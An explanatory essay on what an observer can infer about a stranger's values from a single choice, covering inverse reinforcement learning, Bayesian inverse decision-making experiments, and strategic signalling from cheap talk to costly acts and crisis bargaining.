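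Biologists and economists dispute whether this explains how human generosity evolved. Zefferman (2013) rejects the explanation in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*. Zimmermann and Efferson object that the agents in the model can reciprocate only through tit-for-tat and cannot adjust as they learn more about how long a relationship will last. Delton and Krasnow (2014) reply that the basic reasoning needs no complex theory. Someone who probably won't meet a man from the airport again still loses little by being nice to him and might lose much by being rude. The observer's problem arises as long as doubt about meeting again is a plausible reason for a generous act. She can rule out concern for a future relationship as a stranger's motive only if the stranger is confident that there won't be one.

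### Inverse reinforcement learning and the zero reward

Computer scientists call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation. An algorithm then looks for the policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, that collects the most reward over time. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) instead start with a policy they assume to be optimal and look for the reward functions that would make it optimal.

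A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior. Every policy then collects a total of zero, so every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. Economists can exclude the equivalent utility function for rice and beans by assuming that shoppers prefer more to less, but it isn't obvious what "more" would mean for driving routes or conversations.

Ng and Russell responded by preferring reward functions under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. Later researchers mostly replaced this with a model of noisy rationality, in which an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this model, an agent with a flat reward acts at random, so consistent behavior is evidence against a flat reward. A single act is only weak evidence, because an agent with no preference between hare and stag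 would still take the hare half the time.

Inverse game theory extends the search to several agents, looking for payoffs that would make their observed play an equilibrium. Payoffs of zero for everyone always fit, because they make every combination of strategies an equilibrium. Lehtinen points out another problem with inferring preferences from play. An experimenter who assumes that the theory of play is correct can use people's moves in a bargaining game to measure their preferences, but can't then use the same moves to test the theory.

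### Rational, anti-rational and valueless

These methods assume that the agent is good at getting what she wants, or that her errors are random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner D, which turns her values into actions and includes all her biases. Her policy is π = D(R). They also suppose that the observer already knows π perfectly, so he can learn nothing more by watching her.

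Suppose the observer knows that the stranger takes the hare whenever she can. At least three pairs of values and planners produce exactly this behaviour.

| Reading | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Taking the hare | Does whatever she values most |
| Anti-rational | Avoiding the hare | Does whatever she values least |
| Valueless | Nothing | Takes the hare regardless of her values |

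The valueless reading can be adapted to fit any values. If her planner selects the hare whatever she wants, she could equally want stags, hares or something unrelated to hunting. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that behaviour alone puts no limit on what an agent's reward function might be.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor, but this doesn't rule out the anti-rational reading. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. By this measure, the absurd readings are almost as simple as any explanation of the stranger's behaviour can be. Any pair that explains her behaviour can generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Given a program for her behaviour, the rational reading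 in the table takes only a few more lines of code. One line gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and another picks the action with the highest reward. The other two readings need about as few extra lines.

A sensible account of a real person is probably longer, because it has to specify each of the many ways she fails to get what she wants. For instance, people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number offer different amounts for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of their values has to say how much of each offer comes from this bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that every sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. The result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible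 account is very short.

Their argument about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner D, let −D be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then −D(−R) = D(R), so for every account of the stranger there is another, only a few symbols longer, in which she wants the exact opposite. If she is good at getting what she wants in the first account, she is just as bad at it in the second. An observer cannot use simplicity to determine which account is right.

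All these accounts predict the same behaviour, so an observer who knew her policy and only wanted to predict her actions could ignore the difference. The difference would matter if he wanted to do her a favour, because according to the anti-rational reading she wouldn't want to be given a hare. After a single encounter the observer is worse off, because he doesn't know her policy, and accounts that fit her one choice may predict different choices next.

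### Charity and models of bias

Nobody believes that a hunter who brings home a hare was trying to avoid one. Philosophers have tried to explain what justifies us in ruling this out. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis each discussed radical interpretation, the task of working out what someone believes, wants and means without prior knowledge of any of it. Davidson held that an interpreter must apply a principle of charity, assuming that the person is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. Lewis held that the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that make sense of what the person does, and that are roughly those the interpreter would think appropriate for someone with her history.

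Charity rules out the anti-rational hunter. It helps much less in choosing between a hunter who values the stag at 4 and trusts the other hunter a little, and one who values it at 8 and trusts him less, since both are perfectly reasonable. The interpreter may also judge what is appropriate by what he himself likes, as the observers in Bavard and colleagues' experiment did when they had no evidence. Lewis's interpreter can use the person's whole history to correct himself, whereas someone observing a stranger has only one act to go on.

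Armstrong and Mindermann would count charity as a normative assumption, their term for an assumption about values or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. They note that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgments often agree, from which they infer that people must share such assumptions. That makes their result less bleak than it first appears. It shows that an observer has to assume something about the stranger's rationality, but it leaves open whether the assumptions people normally make are good ones.

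Another approach is to specify particular biases and estimate them together with the values. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this using Bayes's rule in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). One of these biases is hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to what is close at hand. Suppose a woman values a doughnut at 6 and dinner at 10, and she divides each value by 1 plus the number of hours she has to wait. She can either have the doughnut when she reaches the shop or have dinner an hour later. Three hours before she reaches the shop, the doughnut counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the dinner for 10/5 = 2, so she plans to have dinner. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 6 and the dinner for 10/2 = 5, so she eats the doughnut.

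Suppose a woman plans to eat dinner but often buys doughnuts when she reaches the doughnut shop. An observer who assumes that she makes only random errors will eventually conclude that she values doughnuts more. An observer whose model includes hyperbolic discounting can infer from the mismatch between her plans and actions that she values dinner more. This inference depends on comparing her choices at different distances from the shop. If the observer sees her only at the shop door, the model explains her choice equally well whether she loves doughnuts or is merely tempted by them.

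Later results describe more exactly when behaviour determines a reward function. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch showed in 2021 that if an agent's errors follow a known form of noisy rationality, an observer can recover its rewards, apart from a constant, by watching it in sufficiently different environments. But Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in 2024 that if an agent discounts hyperbolically or in another non-standard way, its behaviour generally does not reveal enough about its rewards to work out what would be best for it. So knowing the form of a bias may not be enough, even with plenty of data.

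### Which obstacles more observations remove

| Obstacle | Do more observations remove it? |
|---|---|
| A random slip | Yes, if the stranger faces the same choice several times |
| Options that she has not been offered | Yes, if later choices include them |
| Unknown beliefs | Only if the observer can measure them or hold them constant |
| A systematic bias | Sometimes, if the observer knows what form it takes |
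| Anti-rational and valueless readings | No |
| The zero and unit of her utility scale | No, but they make no difference to her own choices |

Even when an agent's beliefs are unknown, the right choices can separate them from her values. Suppose the stranger finds the hare and the stag equally attractive, so that p·v = 3. The observer then offers her a choice between two ways of getting a hare. She can get one if the other hunter goes after the stag, or if she wins a lottery with a known chance of winning. If she is indifferent when that chance is 1/2, then p is 1/2 and v must be 6. This works only if she maximises expected utility and her trust in the other hunter stays the same throughout. Zambrano cites a similar point by the economist Larry Epstein, that refuting expected utility theory requires choices from at least two sets of options, with the agent's beliefs unchanged between them.

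If the observer meets the stranger again to collect more observations, and she comes to expect further meetings, she has a reason to build a reputation. An agent who cares only about her own coins will then start to behave like a generous one. In the example with tit-for-tat, she would cooperate in nearly all of the ten rounds, and the observer would learn little about whether she is generous. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of someone who tips a waiter in a foreign city that she will never visit again. Her one tip is better evidence of generosity than fifty tips from a regular customer.

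To get more observations without this motive, the observer would have to see her with a series of strangers who could not report to one another. She would also have to believe that nobody was keeping track. Delton and colleagues point out that people can be wrong about whether anyone is watching, just as they can about whether they will meet again, so the tipper may be allowing for the small chance that someone at the next table knows her.

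## The case that a single choice is usable evidence

Many utility functions fit a single choice, but they don't all make it equally probable. Suppose the shopper who bought 6 kilos of rice and 4 of beans cared only about total weight. Any basket that used up her 10 coins would have pleased her equally. Counting in whole kilos, there were 11 such baskets, so she had 1 chance in 11 of ending up with (6, 4). A shopper who always spends 60% of her money on rice would buy (6, 4) every time. The purchase is 11 times as probable if she is the second kind of shopper, so an observer who first thought the two kinds equally likely should now be about 92% confident that she is the second.

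Unlike the axioms of revealed preference, inverse decision-making uses probability. It takes a model of how likely an agent with given values is to make each choice, and uses it to infer an agent's values from the choice they made. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) set out a simple version in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* and tested whether people's judgments agree with it.

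### From values to choices and back

In the worked example, the stranger may take one of three candies, A, B or X. Under the observer's prior, each candy independently has a 0.6 probability of being worth 1 to her and a 0.4 probability of being worth 2.

The choice model is the logit model, the same noisy rationality that researchers assume in inverse reinforcement learning. Economists also use it to predict what consumers will buy. It gives the probability that she picks option j as

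exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ),

where Uⱼ is the utility of option j, exp(U) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power U, and the sum runs over everything on offer. If X is worth 2 and the other two are worth 1, she takes X with probability e²/(e² + e + e), or about 0.58. Better options are more likely but never certain. The randomness stands for influences the observer can't see, such as a wish for variety or a worry about calories.

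The observer doesn't know what A and B are worth to her either, so he has to average over the possibilities.

| What A and B are worth | Probability | Chance she takes X if it is worth 2 | Chance she takes X if it is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0.36 | 0.576 | 0.333 |
| One 1, the other 2 | 0.48 | 0.422 | 0.212 |
| Both 2 | 0.16 | 0.333 | 0.155 |
| Average | | 0.463 | 0.247 |

She takes X. The likelihood ratio is 0.463/0.247, or about 1.9. The prior odds that X is worth 2 were 0.4 to 0.6, and multiplying them by 1.9 gives posterior odds of about 1.25 to 1. The probability that X is worth 2 rises from 0.40 to 0.556.

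Her choice leaves the observer slightly less sure what X is worth. His probability that X is worth 2 rises from 0.40 to 0.556, which is closer to an even chance, so the variance of his estimate rises from 0.240 to 0.247. Her choice was still evidence, but it was only strong enough to replace his lean towards 1 with a weaker lean towards 2.

### What she turned down

Suppose Alice orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. But Jern and colleagues point out that if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have ordered it for the cookie. The logit model handles such cases without extra rules if the observer assumes that a box's utility is the sum of the utilities of its contents.

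The table below uses the same prior as before. In every row the stranger ends up with X, and only the alternatives and the rest of her bag change.

| What she took | What she turned down | Likelihood ratio | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Nothing, as there was no other option | 1 | 40% |
| X and A | X and B | 1 | 40% |
| X and A | B | 1.2 | 45% |
| X | A | 1.6 | 51% |
| X | A or B | 1.9 | 56% |
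| X | A bag containing A, B, C and D | 2.6 | 63% |

When both bags contain X, her choice can't depend on how much she likes it, so the observer learns nothing about X. Taking X and A over B is weak evidence that she likes X, because people usually prefer two candies to one and she may have wanted A. Giving up four candies for one X is the strongest evidence in the table.

Even so, no choice in this small example could raise the probability above 64%. If X is worth 2 instead of 1, exp(U) for the bag she took is e times as large, and the chance that she takes that bag grows by at most the same factor. The likelihood ratio therefore stays below 2.72 however much she gives up. To learn more from one choice, the observer needs a prior under which people's values differ more than they do here.

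In their experiments, Jern and colleagues used a wider prior, a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 for each candy. Under that prior, if someone gives up a bag of four other candies for X, the probability that X is her favourite of the five rises from 20% to 90%. But under the model, the chance of someone making that choice is only about 1 in 1,556. If the options are instead a bag of four candies that includes X and a bag with one other candy, nearly everyone takes the four, and the probability that X is her favourite stays at 20%. A single choice can therefore reveal a great deal, but an observer who doesn't control the options will seldom see one that does.

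### Whether people draw the same conclusions

Jern and colleagues gave 85 students a set of 47 cards, each showing a choice in which someone had picked an option that included X. For 43 students, the options were bags of candy, and the students ranked the cards by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. The other 42 read that the options were sets of electric shocks and ranked the cards by how strongly each suggested that the person could tolerate shock X.

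The students' average ranking of the candy cards had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the model's ranking. For the shocks, the correlation was 0.90 when the model ordered the cards by the estimated utility of X, and 0.93 when it ordered them by the probability that X was the most tolerable shock. The researchers had not adjusted the model to fit the students' answers.

Two simpler rules, each using only half of the comparison that a likelihood ratio makes, did much worse. The first ranks a card by how probable the choice would be for someone who liked X best. Its correlation with the students' rankings was −0.51 for candies and −0.28 for shocks. A person with only one bag on offer is certain to take it, so this rule ranks a choice that reveals nothing at the top. The second ranks a card by how surprising the choice is overall, and its correlations were 0.74 and 0.59. If someone picks at random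 from four bags that all contain X, the chance of picking that particular bag is only 1 in 4, so this rule treats the choice as fairly surprising even though it is no evidence of a taste for X.

People might also follow rules of thumb, such as counting how many candies the person gave up. Jern and colleagues built a rival model from ten features of this kind and fitted their weights to the students' rankings. For candies, it couldn't match inverse decision-making even with all ten features. For shocks, it did better with only two, but on cards it had not been fitted to, its average correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.90 for inverse decision-making. When they analysed the shock rankings of 39 students individually, a single feature described 21 of the students better than inverse decision-making did. The evidence that people invert a choice model is thus stronger for choices among good things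 than for choices among bad ones.

Rules of thumb also give no answer when they conflict. For example, Lee takes a bag with candies X and A and turns down two bags of two candies each, while Rachel takes a bag with only X and turns down two bags of one candy each. Lee gave up more, which suggests that he likes X more, but he may have been after A. The psychologist Darren Newtson found in 1974 that people thought choices like Rachel's showed the stronger preference, and he couldn't explain why. Under the inverse model, Rachel's choice is also slightly stronger evidence of liking X, because even a person who loves X might prefer one of the other two-candy bags to X and A together. Jern and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 people, who on average also judged that Rachel had the stronger preference.

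Young children seem to notice the alternatives as well. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in *The Child as Econometrician* (2014) in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. Each child then twice picked a toy for Squirrel. When the box had held only discs, children gave him the disc an average of 0.96 times out of 2. When only 18% of the toys were discs, they gave it to him 1.67 times. A puppet with no preference would draw five discs in a row from the second box about once in 5,300 attempts. A single draw would have given the children much weaker evidence, because an indifferent puppet takes a disc 18% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a puppet that always takes discs would be only 5.6.

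### Using other people in place of a history

An observer can base his prior about a stranger's values on what other people value. Econometricians do this with the mixed logit model, in which each consumer follows the logit formula but utilities vary across the population. They use many consumers' choices to estimate which tastes are common and how widely tastes vary. That estimate serves as the prior for a new consumer, and they update it with that consumer's single choice.

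Lucas and colleagues used the same model to explain a change in how toddlers treat strangers. In an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, a child watched an adult taste raw broccoli with pleasure and goldfish crackers with disgust, the reverse of most children's tastes. The adult then held out a hand and asked for some food. Only 1 in 8 of the 14-month-olds offered the broccoli, compared with 69% of the 18-month-olds.

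In Lucas and colleagues' simulations, a learner weighs whether everybody has the same tastes or each person has her own. If tastes are shared, the learner's many choices of crackers are evidence about what the adult wants, and they outweigh what the adult did. If tastes differ, only the adult's behaviour is evidence. A learner who has seen few choices should prefer the simpler hypothesis, that tastes are shared, because a few disagreements could be noise. As the learner sees more of what a parent and a sibling choose, small but steady differences make it more probable that tastes differ, and the learner starts offering broccoli even though the adult's behaviour hasn't changed. The researchers invented the family's tastes, and the simulations show that the shift could be rational but not that toddlers reason this way.

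Information about other people can also help an observer separate a stranger's values from the stranger's circumstances. Suppose Bob climbs a tree and picks an apple. He may have found the climb hard and badly wanted the apple, or found it easy and only mildly wanted the apple. Or he may have climbed for fun and taken the apple because it was there. Watching Bob on other days would help distinguish these explanations, but Jara-Ettinger and Gweon (2017), in *Minimal covariation data support future one-shot inferences about unobservable properties*, propose that a little information about other agents and the world can do so too. They found that people given such information could infer a new agent's properties from one event, and that a model in which agents maximise utility closely matched these people's judgments.

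Suppose climbing takes Bob either 1 or 5 units of effort, measured on the same scale as how much he wants the apple, and the observer doesn't know which. If he doesn't climb for fun, his climb shows only that the apple is worth at least 1 to him. If the observer then learns, from watching several other people struggle, that the climb takes 5 units for someone of Bob's build, the same climb shows that the apple is worth at least 5 to him. Watching the others told the observer how much effort Bob's climb took, though nothing about his taste in apples.

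When tastes differ between groups, the observer has to decide which people the stranger resembles. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) gives the example of a vegan in an unfamiliar restaurant, who gains little by copying a committed meat-eater who knows the menu well. In the paper's model, a learner groups the people she has already observed by their apparent preferences, then uses visible features to guess which group a new person belongs to. Participants in the experiments chose whom to copy as the model predicts, including when they had never seen the person act. They also considered whether group membership mattered for the choice at hand. A visible feature is useful only if it correlates with the relevant preference, so a badge showing how a stranger votes may not help the observer guess what she eats.

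### One decision to split or steal

Choices between candies have the advantage of not depending on what anyone else will do. In the British game show *Golden Balls*, two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, modelled what observers conclude about a player's motives from this one decision.

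In their model a player cares about money, dislikes getting more than the other player, and dislikes getting less. Call the strengths of these motives m, a and d, and let p be the probability she gives to the other player splitting. With a pot of 100, and leaving out the complications for now, splitting is worth

50pm − 100(1 − p)d,

because she gets 50 if the other player splits and falls 100 behind if he steals. Stealing is worth 100p(m − a), because she gets 100 but comes out 100 ahead if he splits, and if he steals they both leave with nothing. Splitting is therefore better when

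p(2a − m) > 2(1 − p)d.

The right-hand side can't be negative, so a player who splits must have a greater than m/2, whatever she believes about her opponent. As with the hare and the stag, only the cooperative choice puts a limit on her values, because a player who steals may just be cautious. With m = 0.4, a = 0.6 and d = 0.5, for example, she would split with someone she trusted, but she steals if she thinks the chance that he will split is below about 56%.

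Houlihan and colleagues' full model weakens even the first conclusion. Players choose by the logit rule, so a split may be an error. They also play in front of an audience, and the model adds three weights for how much a player cares about what viewers will infer about her. A selfish player may split to look fair. One decision therefore slightly shifts the observer's probabilities for six motives and one belief, all at once.

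Online participants who saw only a player's decision made judgments much like the model's. They thought a player who split cared less about money than one who stole, was more bothered by gaining an unfair advantage, was less bothered by losing out, and cared more about not seeming greedy. They thought a player who stole cared more about looking like a strong competitor whom others couldn't easily exploit. When several motives could explain a single social choice, people evidently use it to update their beliefs about all of them.

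### What hesitation adds

The logit model doesn't include how long the stranger took to choose. Gates and colleagues extended inverse decision-making to response times with the drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence. A running total starts at zero and drifts towards one option at a rate μ proportional to the difference in utility between the two, while random noise pushes it up and down. The stranger chooses when the total reaches a threshold, θ for one option or −θ for the other.

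If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the average time to decide is

(θ/μ) · tanh(μθ),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With a threshold of 2, an agent with almost no preference (μ = 0.1) takes 3.9 units of time on average, and one with a strong preference (μ = 1) takes 1.9. An observer who knows the threshold can therefore read a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference.

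In their first experiment, Gates and colleagues showed 415 people videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Participants rated the strength of the person's preference from 0 (none) to 50 (strongest). Ratings fell by about 2.9 points for each extra second the person took to choose. Roughly one participant in ten gave the chosen item the highest rating however long the choice took.

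The formula also shows how an observer can misread a slow choice. If the threshold is doubled to 4, the agent with the strong preference takes 4.0 units of time on average, about as long as the hasty agent who hardly cares. A stranger who chooses slowly may therefore be torn between the options or just careful. Participants in Gates and colleagues' later experiments allowed for this when they knew the chooser's state of mind, and drew weaker conclusions from the timing when they knew she was being careless. In a single encounter, the observer often doesn't know whether the chooser is a careful person.

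When Bavard and colleagues compared their observers with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, the observers came close to it if they saw choices but fell well short if they saw only decision times. The researchers suggest that the full calculation, which requires updating beliefs about five quantities after every decision, may be too complex, and that people may misjudge what counts as a fast decision. Seeing the times as well as the choices didn't help the observers, but 12 varied choices already show how strong a preference is. Because a single choice doesn't show this, hesitation may matter more in a single encounter than it did in their experiment.

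### Reasoning like the model and being right

These results mostly show that people reason as the models do. But people and models can agree and both be mistaken, and none of these experiments shows how accurately people judge a real stranger from a single choice. The candy choosers in Jern and colleagues' experiments were hypothetical, so they had no true preferences for the students to get right or wrong. Houlihan and colleagues made up their game-show scenarios and say they did not test whether observers' judgments were accurate. Bavard and colleagues did compare observers' estimates with the measured preferences of real people, but the observers gave their first revised estimate only after four decisions.

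An observer who correctly applies Bayes's rule draws the conclusion that follows from his assumptions. That conclusion may still be wrong about the stranger if his prior or his estimate of how often she errs is wrong, and he can't check either of them in a single encounter.

How confident an observer should be after seeing a choice depends partly on the prior. In the candy example, the likelihood ratio for taking X over A and B is 1.9. If only one person in ten values X at 2, her choice raises the probability that she does from 10% to 17%. If eight in ten do, it rises from 80% to 88%. The likelihood ratio also depends on what the observer believes about the rejected candies. It is 2.1 if everyone values both of them at 2, and 1.7 if everyone values both at 1.

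Jern and colleagues report that changing the mean and spread of their prior barely changed the model's fit. That result concerns the order in which the model ranks the cards, but an observer deciding what to offer a stranger needs the probability itself, which depends on the prior. People may also get their priors from a poor source, as Bavard and colleagues' observers did when they used themselves as a guide to others.

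To vary the error rate, replace exp(U) in the logit formula with exp(λU). The number λ measures how closely choices follow values. At λ = 0 the stranger picks at random, and as λ grows she makes fewer errors. Jern and colleagues' example has λ = 1. With their prior, taking X over A and B has these effects:

| How often she would take a candy worth 1 over one worth 2 | λ | Likelihood ratio | Probability that X is worth 2 |
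|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 44% | 0.25 | 1.2 | 44% |
| 27% | 1 | 1.9 | 56% |
| 2% | 4 | 4.9 | 77% |
| Never | Infinite | 5.4 | 78% |

A stranger's choice leaves some doubt about what she values even if she never errs, because she may value all three candies at 1, in which case she takes X a third of the time.

The observer can't tell from a single choice which row he is in. The formula depends only on λ multiplied by U, so a careless person with strong preferences behaves exactly like a careful one with mild preferences. The observer has to judge from the situation. Jern and colleagues remark that people choosing between $10 and $20 would hardly ever take the $10, so an observer should assume far fewer errors there than with candies. Their participants did not expect people to choose perfectly. In a third experiment, 30 people treated someone who picked the same candy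 several times as showing a stronger preference than someone who picked it once, which makes sense only if the first pick might have been due to chance or to something they couldn't see.

The logit model can also make errors that no value of λ will fix. In a standard example, a commuter can drive or take a red bus, and the city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Someone who likes driving and the bus equally should still drive half the time, but the logit model lowers her chance of driving to a third. When the model is used to infer her tastes from her choice, it therefore treats driving as stronger evidence of a taste for driving if there are two buses. With the prior from the candy example, the probability that driving is worth 2 to her is 55% with two buses and 51% with one, even though the second bus adds no real alternative. Jern and colleagues note that a probit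 model can avoid this mistake because it allows the unseen influences on similar options to be correlated. It gave nearly the same fit to their students' rankings, with correlations of 0.97 for candies and 0.90 for shocks, so that experiment couldn't have shown which model describes real choosers better.

An observer can be more confident about the direction of the inference than about its size. In the error table, every λ above 0 gives a likelihood ratio above 1, so taking X makes it more probable that she values X highly. An observer who has no idea how error-prone she is can still put the probability between 40% and 78%, provided he trusts the prior. The direction would reverse only if she tended to choose what she likes least, the anti-rational reading that behaviour alone can't exclude. If he assumes that strangers usually do somewhat better than chance at getting what they want, one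 choice is evidence about her values, though he may need to know a good deal about other people to say how strong that evidence is.

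## What a stranger's claims and costly acts convey

A stranger who wants a loan or an ally has a reason to mislead an observer, unlike someone who happens to be seen picking a candy. She can choose her words and acts for their effect on him, so how much he can learn about her values from them depends on whether someone with different values would have said or done the same.

### Promises before a prisoner's dilemma

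Suppose an observer and a stranger are about to play the prisoner's dilemma for coins, with the payoffs given earlier. The observer will cooperate only if he thinks the stranger will too, so he asks what she plans to do. If she means to cooperate, a promise that he believes gets her 3 coins instead of 0. If she means to defect, the same promise gets her 5 coins instead of 1. Both kinds of stranger therefore promise to cooperate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer's prior doesn't change. If he believed promises anyway, he would lose to every defector he met.

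A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same point about job interviews. A firm could ask applicants how good they are, but they would all say they are good.

The promise is uninformative because even a defector wants the observer to cooperate. In the stag hunt, a hunter who plans to take the hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, so she gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt the stag. A hunter who wants the stag does gain by saying so, so the promise can be informative there. But even a small advantage from sending the other hunter away, such as having the hares to herself, would give the hare hunter a reason to lie.

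### Claims when interests partly agree

Most encounters fall between these two games. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a costless message can convey when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things. They found that in equilibrium the speaker reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

Suppose a stranger asks the observer for firewood. She needs ω loads, where ω is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The observer wants to give her exactly ω, but she wants ω + b, where b is her bias. If she gets y loads, he loses (y − ω)² and she loses (y − ω − b)².

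With b = 0.1, the stranger can't credibly state an exact figure. If he believed whatever she said, she would claim 0.6 when she needed 0.5. If he subtracted 0.1 to allow for this, she would claim 0.7.

She can credibly say "a little" or "a lot", if the line between them is in the right place. Call it t. On hearing "a little" he gives t/2, the middle of the lower interval, and on hearing "a lot" he gives (1 + t)/2. A stranger whose need is exactly t must find the two amounts equally good, or people near the line would switch to the other claim. She wants t + 0.1, so this must be halfway between them:

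t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4,

which gives t = 0.3. He gives 0.15 of a load for "a little" and 0.65 for "a lot". A stranger who needs 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so she tells the truth even though she would like more than he will give her.

With more intervals, the same reasoning at each dividing line makes every interval 4b longer than the one below it. For N intervals, these increases take up 2N(N − 1)b of the scale, so N intervals are possible only if

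2N(N − 1)b < 1.

At b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so at most two are possible. At b = 0.01, up to seven are possible. When b is 0.25 or more, even two are impossible, and the stranger's words convey nothing.

A modest claim is more precise than a large one because she is tempted to exaggerate. "A little" narrows her need to a range of 0.3, and "a lot" only to a range of 0.7. Both still gain from the exchange on average. With b = 0.1, his expected loss falls from 0.083 without a message to 0.031 with one, and hers falls from 0.093 to 0.041.

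These figures are an upper limit on what she can convey. By Crawford and Sobel's theorem, as set out in lecture slides from Columbia University, there is an equilibrium for every number of intervals from one to the maximum. In the equilibrium with one interval, the observer ignores whatever she says, so she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and he is right to ignore them. Two strangers have no past conversations from which to work out which equilibrium they are in.

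The model also assumes that the observer knows her bias, b, which is a fact about her values and possibly the one he most wants to learn. If he thinks b is 0.1 when it is 0.5, he will treat "a lot" as informative even though she would say it no matter how much she needed.

### Acts that cost one type more than another

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how an act can convey what words fail to. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) quotes a later definition in which Spence describes an activity whose cost to a seller varies with the quality of the product. A buyer who can't see the quality can then judge it by whether the seller thought the activity worth doing.

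Suppose the observer will lend only to strangers who meet him at six in the morning. Getting there lowers a reliable person's utility by 2 and an unreliable person's by 6, and the loan adds 4 for either. A reliable stranger comes because she gains 4 − 2 = 2, while an unreliable one stays away because she would lose 2. The observer can therefore tell from a single act that anyone who turns up is reliable.

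If the loan is worth 7 instead, the reliable stranger gains 5 by coming and the unreliable one gains 1, so both turn up and the observer learns nothing. The act separates them only when the loan is worth between 2 and 6. To separate them again, the observer could ask for two early meetings, which would cost the reliable stranger 4 and the unreliable one 12, but the reliable stranger would then spend more than half the value of the loan on proving herself.

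Real costs vary within each type, so the evidence usually weakens gradually as the loan grows. Suppose the cost to reliable people is spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the cost to unreliable people between 3 and 9. When the loan is worth 4, all the reliable people and one-sixth of the unreliable ones turn up, so the likelihood ratio is 6. When it is worth 7, all the reliable people and two-thirds of the unreliable ones turn up, and the ratio falls to 1.5. If one stranger in four is reliable, the probability that a stranger who turns up is reliable is 67% with the smaller loan and 33% with the larger one.

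An act can be expensive without being informative. If the early meeting cost both types 3, both would come for a loan worth 4. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* distinguishes signals like Spence's from burned money, which costs every type the same. Burning money can be informative when the types differ in what they stand to gain. A stranger who gives up 3 coins to be considered for a loan shows that the chance of getting it is worth at least 3 to her, but an unreliable borrower may want the loan just as much. The next section describes other procedures designed to elicit such a figure directly.

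### Bargaining and threats of war

States often face these problems in a crisis, when neither side knows what the other would fight for. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight at all when war is costly and some settlement would usually leave both better off. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30.

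Now suppose state A doesn't know whether fighting would cost state B $20 or $5. Fearon measures this cost relative to the value of winning, so a low figure may mean that B cares a lot about what is in dispute. If fighting would cost B $5, war is worth $45 to B. Suppose also that the two states settle at the midpoint of the range of deals A thinks both would accept. B gets $50 if A thinks war would cost B $20, and $57.50 if A thinks it would cost $5. B would therefore like A to believe the lower figure, whichever is true, so A learns nothing when B claims it.

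Fearon proves a similar result for a model in which A makes a demand and B either accepts it or fights. If B can first announce anything without penalty, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, except in equilibria where A picks its demand at random. The risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent.

He finds the same pattern in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia would want to seem determined whether or not it was. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Leaders also had reasons to say too little. The German chancellor hid how firmly he supported Austria because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so an observer couldn't assume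 that a state with strong aims would announce them.

Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if it is costly in a way that might deter a less determined state from sending it. Mobilising troops can do this by creating a real risk of war. In the $100 example, suppose A gives B $57.50 if B mobilises and war doesn't break out, and $50 if B doesn't mobilise. If war would cost B $20, mobilising is worth it only when the chance of war is below 27%, but if war would cost B $5, the limit rises to 60%. A mobilisation with a 40% chance of war therefore shows A which kind of state it faces, but two times in five it leads to a war that neither wanted.

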